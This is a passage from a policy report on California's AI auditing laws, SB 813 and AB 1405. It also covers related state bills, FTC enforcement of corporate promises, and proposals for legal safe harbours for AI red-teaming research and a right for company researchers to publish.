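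The registration rule could also cause trouble for watchdogs. The ban applies to any "person", and AB 1405 doesn't define the word "audit" on its own. Someone might therefore argue that the Midas Project carried out an unregistered audit when it compared OpenAI's published safety ratings with the company's promises under SB 53. That would be a strained reading, since the group used public documents and had no client. The agency could settle the question by stating that public criticism and academic research don't require registration.

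### The legal shield that legislators removed

SB 813 has changed substantially since its March 2025 version, under which the attorney general would have appointed private bodies to certify AI products. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defence in court unless the defendant had acted intentionally.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
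|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification defeats the claim, except for intentional misconduct |
| Amendment agreed in April 2025 | The court presumes that the developer of a certified product took due care, but contrary evidence can overcome this |
| Law signed in September 2026 | An audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive |

The Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) illustrated the problem using the example of a company that puts certified software in its self-driving cars, notices serious faults and deploys the cars anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't have recovered damages from the company or the software's developer. The committee also warned that companies would have a reason not to examine a certified product, since knowing about a danger could make the harm look intentional. Critics fear that disclosure laws create the same incentive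 to avoid research, but in this case excessive legal protection would have created it.

Certifiers would also have competed for customers, which could have led them to lower their standards. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier. Supporters, including a group of academics, replied that independent experts could update standards faster than a government agency and that legal certainty would encourage companies to meet those standards. The Consumer Attorneys of California answered that courts can already consider whether a company complied with good standards.

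The final law largely adopts the attorneys' view. A developer can show a jury a favourable audit, and the injured person can show that the audit missed the fault or that managers ignored it. This gives companies less reason to buy an audit than the original shield would have, but it also makes a certificate from a poor audit less useful to them.

### Company support and the objection about conflicting standards

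OpenAI endorsed both bills on the day Newsom signed them. In the company's statement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI would prefer Congress to require independent assessments. Federal rules could set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to highly sensitive information. Until then, Lehane wants states to adopt similar safeguards that Congress can later turn into national law. He also says a recent jump in AI capabilities changed OpenAI's mind about some of the bills it was endorsing.

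The endorsement is useful evidence that a leading developer accepts state-recognised auditors, although OpenAI gave up little by supporting SB 813, which doesn't oblige it to admit one. Its support for Illinois's SB 315 is stronger evidence because that law makes audits compulsory. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July. The law requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor is entitled to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, state authorities can read the full report, and the company must publish a summary.

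Anthropic also supported the Illinois bill, but it was not among SB 813's registered supporters in July. Its own proposals go further than California's laws. In a June 2026 essay quoted by the California State Assembly, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and said the government should be able to block models that fail safety tests. A framework Anthropic released with the essay would require developers of advanced AI to regularly engage at least one independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's risk report.

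Anthropic's framework comes close to giving these evaluators a right to publish. They would have to protect confidential information, such as a model's design, cost or size, but otherwise "should generally not be restricted in what they can publish", including criticism of how the developer treated them. Anthropic had more control over METR's embedded work in November, when it could redact anything that wasn't already public. A law based on the framework might therefore restrict Anthropic more than its agreement with METR did, depending on how the law defined confidential information.

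Industry groups mainly object that standards could conflict. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California bills because national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). TechNet, another trade group, pointed to separate proposals in Ohio and Connecticut and warned that companies could face technically incompatible rules.

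This is a reasonable concern about AB 1405, because an auditor working in several states may have to meet several sets of rules. It applies less to SB 813, which imposes no audit and tells the agency to follow existing standards where practicable. The agency must also try to accept reports that companies have prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. Legislators dropped a proposed seven-member standards commission, which the California Chamber of Commerce had said couldn't have enough expertise for every industry that uses AI.

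A single federal system would address most of the objection. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year and give it unredacted records and access to staff. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

### What California may make mandatory

Newsom signed more AI laws on 30 September. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes measures on workplaces, health care, digital watermarks, fraud and gene synthesis. For example, employers can't rely on AI alone to dismiss or discipline someone. The new laws don't make SB 813's voluntary audits compulsory, and none of the measures it describes gives AI researchers a right to publish.

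Newsom's administration proposed a much stronger system on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations that would let the state:

- set baseline safety standards for all AI companies;
- require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use;
- order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency;
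- limit the use of AI to design more powerful successors without human input.

Mandatory testing during training would fill a large gap in SB 813. A company could no longer avoid scrutiny by declining to hire a verifier, and evaluators could look for dangers before a model's release, as Apollo Research recommends. The announcement doesn't describe the publication rules, which would determine whether the public learned of those dangers.

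These are still recommendations, and the legislature would have to turn most of them into law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any resulting bills. Newsom has ordered state agencies to speed up their work on SB 813 and AB 1405, but the order doesn't make the audits compulsory.

### A safe harbour for good-faith research

Recognised auditors usually work with a company's consent, but many useful discoveries come from people who use a product and try to make it fail. A researcher testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm may have to pose as a suicidal teenager and send hundreds of prompts. This can break the company's terms of use, and an automated system may close the account before the study is finished.

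In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A legal safe harbour would stop companies from suing researchers who do this work in good faith and follow rules on privacy and disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would stop companies from suspending these researchers' accounts for doing it.

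The second protection is harder to provide, because a criminal looking for bomb-making instructions can send the same prompts as a researcher. Companies reasonably fear that attackers would claim to be scientists. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers, or giving suspended researchers an independent appeal. Vetting would help a professor more than an unknown student or freelance journalist, so a good scheme would probably need both vetting and appeals.

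More than 350 people, including researchers, lawyers and journalists, signed an open letter supporting the idea. They had reason to worry about account bans, because Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had banned the artist Reid Southen after he published images from it that closely resembled scenes from films.

Companies have granted some of this protection voluntarily. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues thought its scope was still unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published standard wording that companies can use to authorise good-faith AI research. The wording protects researchers only if a company adopts it, and the company can usually change its terms for future research.

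Companies that reward people for finding faults don't necessarily let them publish what they find. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to anyone who could find a single prompt that defeated ChatGPT agent's safeguards on ten questions about biology. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Such an agreement is understandable for a method that could help someone make a weapon, but it would be much harder to justify for a study of bad medical advice.

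American law gives outside researchers only partial protection. Since 2022, Justice Department policy has told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover research on bias or harmful advice from AI models. In 2024 the Copyright Office refused to exempt AI safety research from a ban on bypassing digital locks, although the Justice Department supported an exemption. The office refused largely because the researchers' problems came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from the ban.

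California's expert group on frontier AI also argued for a safe harbour in June 2025. The state later adopted whistleblower protection and a system for recognising auditors, but none of SB 53, SB 813 or AB 1405 contains a safe harbour for outside researchers. As of early December 2026, no American statute or federal rule appears to have created a general safe harbour for AI safety research. Evaluators in Europe have a somewhat firmer promise in the AI Act's code of practice, but only from companies that signed it.

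Even a statutory safe harbour wouldn't give outsiders a company's internal data or protect an employee who supplied it.

### When a public promise becomes enforceable

A company may break the law by misleading people about a promise, even if it had no legal duty to make that promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. It generally has to show that a company said or omitted something likely to mislead reasonable customers, and that the statement or omission was important enough to affect their choices.

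The FTC used this power to enforce Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States, which a European court struck down in 2020. American companies could choose whether to join, but if they publicly and falsely claimed to follow its rules, the FTC could treat that as deception. It took action against dozens of companies. The FTC could enforce a voluntary code on research independence in the same way.

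Suppose an AI company tells hospitals that outside evaluators can publish whatever they find about its medical chatbot, but its contracts let it block any report. A hospital might buy the chatbot because of that assurance, so the FTC would have a plausible case. The case would be much weaker if the promise appeared only in a staff handbook, because customers wouldn't have relied on it. If the company meant the promise when it made it and openly dropped it a year later, the FTC might have no case.

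The penalties can also come late. For a first deception, the FTC often obtains an order against future violations rather than a fine. Facebook agreed to such an order, which became final in 2012, after the agency accused it of breaking its privacy promises. In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated the order. A fine imposed seven years after a company blocked a paper would do little for the researcher who wrote it, and individuals can't sue under the FTC Act.

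California law may reach further. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's Supreme Court ruled that a company's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, and so be subject to false advertising laws. By similar reasoning, a company's false public claim that its researchers are free to publish might be unlawful, even though the claim is about how the company treats its staff. The attorney general could sue, but since 2004 private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property.

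The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry into possible consumer-protection violations, CBS News reported. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and lead to changes in how it designs its models.

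The FTC can issue a subpoena without finding that a company broke the law, and it has announced no findings against either company. Nothing public suggests that it is examining promises about researchers or outside evaluators. But the inquiry shows that the agency can use an old law to demand records about AI safety, without needing a new one from Congress.

As with SB 53, enforcement gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, so it works best when customers, staff or a separate law press them to make specific ones.

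### Support for a legal right to publish

Endorsing outside assessment is different from supporting the freedom of a company's own researchers, and the public record on the two is very uneven.

| Proposal | Legal status in early December 2026 | Public supporters include | Opposition or resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-recognised verifiers (SB 813) | Enacted, but voluntary and not yet operating | OpenAI; Fathom; Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor | TechNet and the Business Software Alliance |
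| Auditor registry (AB 1405) | Enacted; registration compulsory for covered audits from 2029 | OpenAI, Omidyar Network and the campaign group Oakland Privacy | Industry groups including TechCA and the Business Software Alliance |
| Safe harbour for outside AI research | No general American statute; some company promises | More than 350 signatories of the 2024 letter | Companies' concerns about attackers posing as researchers |
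| Right of AI company staff to publish | No statute or bill apparent | No major AI company apparent | Trade-secret, security and competitiveness objections |

Omidyar Network (2026) supported the two California bills together, and the Senate Judiciary Committee recorded Oakland Privacy's support for AB 1405 in 2025. Neither bill gives AI company employees a right to publish, so these endorsements don't show support for such a right.

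Some proposals come closer to protecting research independence inside AI companies. The Right to Warn signatories asked companies to let staff criticise them publicly, but didn't ask legislators to require it. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports to officials and managers, but not research papers. The Scientific Integrity Act, which Representative Paul Tonko has repeatedly introduced, would restrict political interference with scientists' findings, but it concerns federal agencies and Congress hasn't passed it.

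A right to publish is probably harder to support than audits because it takes more control from the company. An executive who backs audits may still be able to choose the auditor, limit access and keep the report private. A researcher with a right to publish could release a damaging finding on a date the executive didn't choose. Organisations that sell audits also have a commercial reason to lobby for them, while few organised groups lobby for company researchers who want to publish.

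Some AI companies might accept a carefully limited right, despite the lack of endorsements. A bill could cover findings about harm, allow a short security review and exclude training methods. OpenAI and Anthropic might accept some version of this because they have supported compulsory outside audits, but legislators don't appear to have asked them about such a bill.
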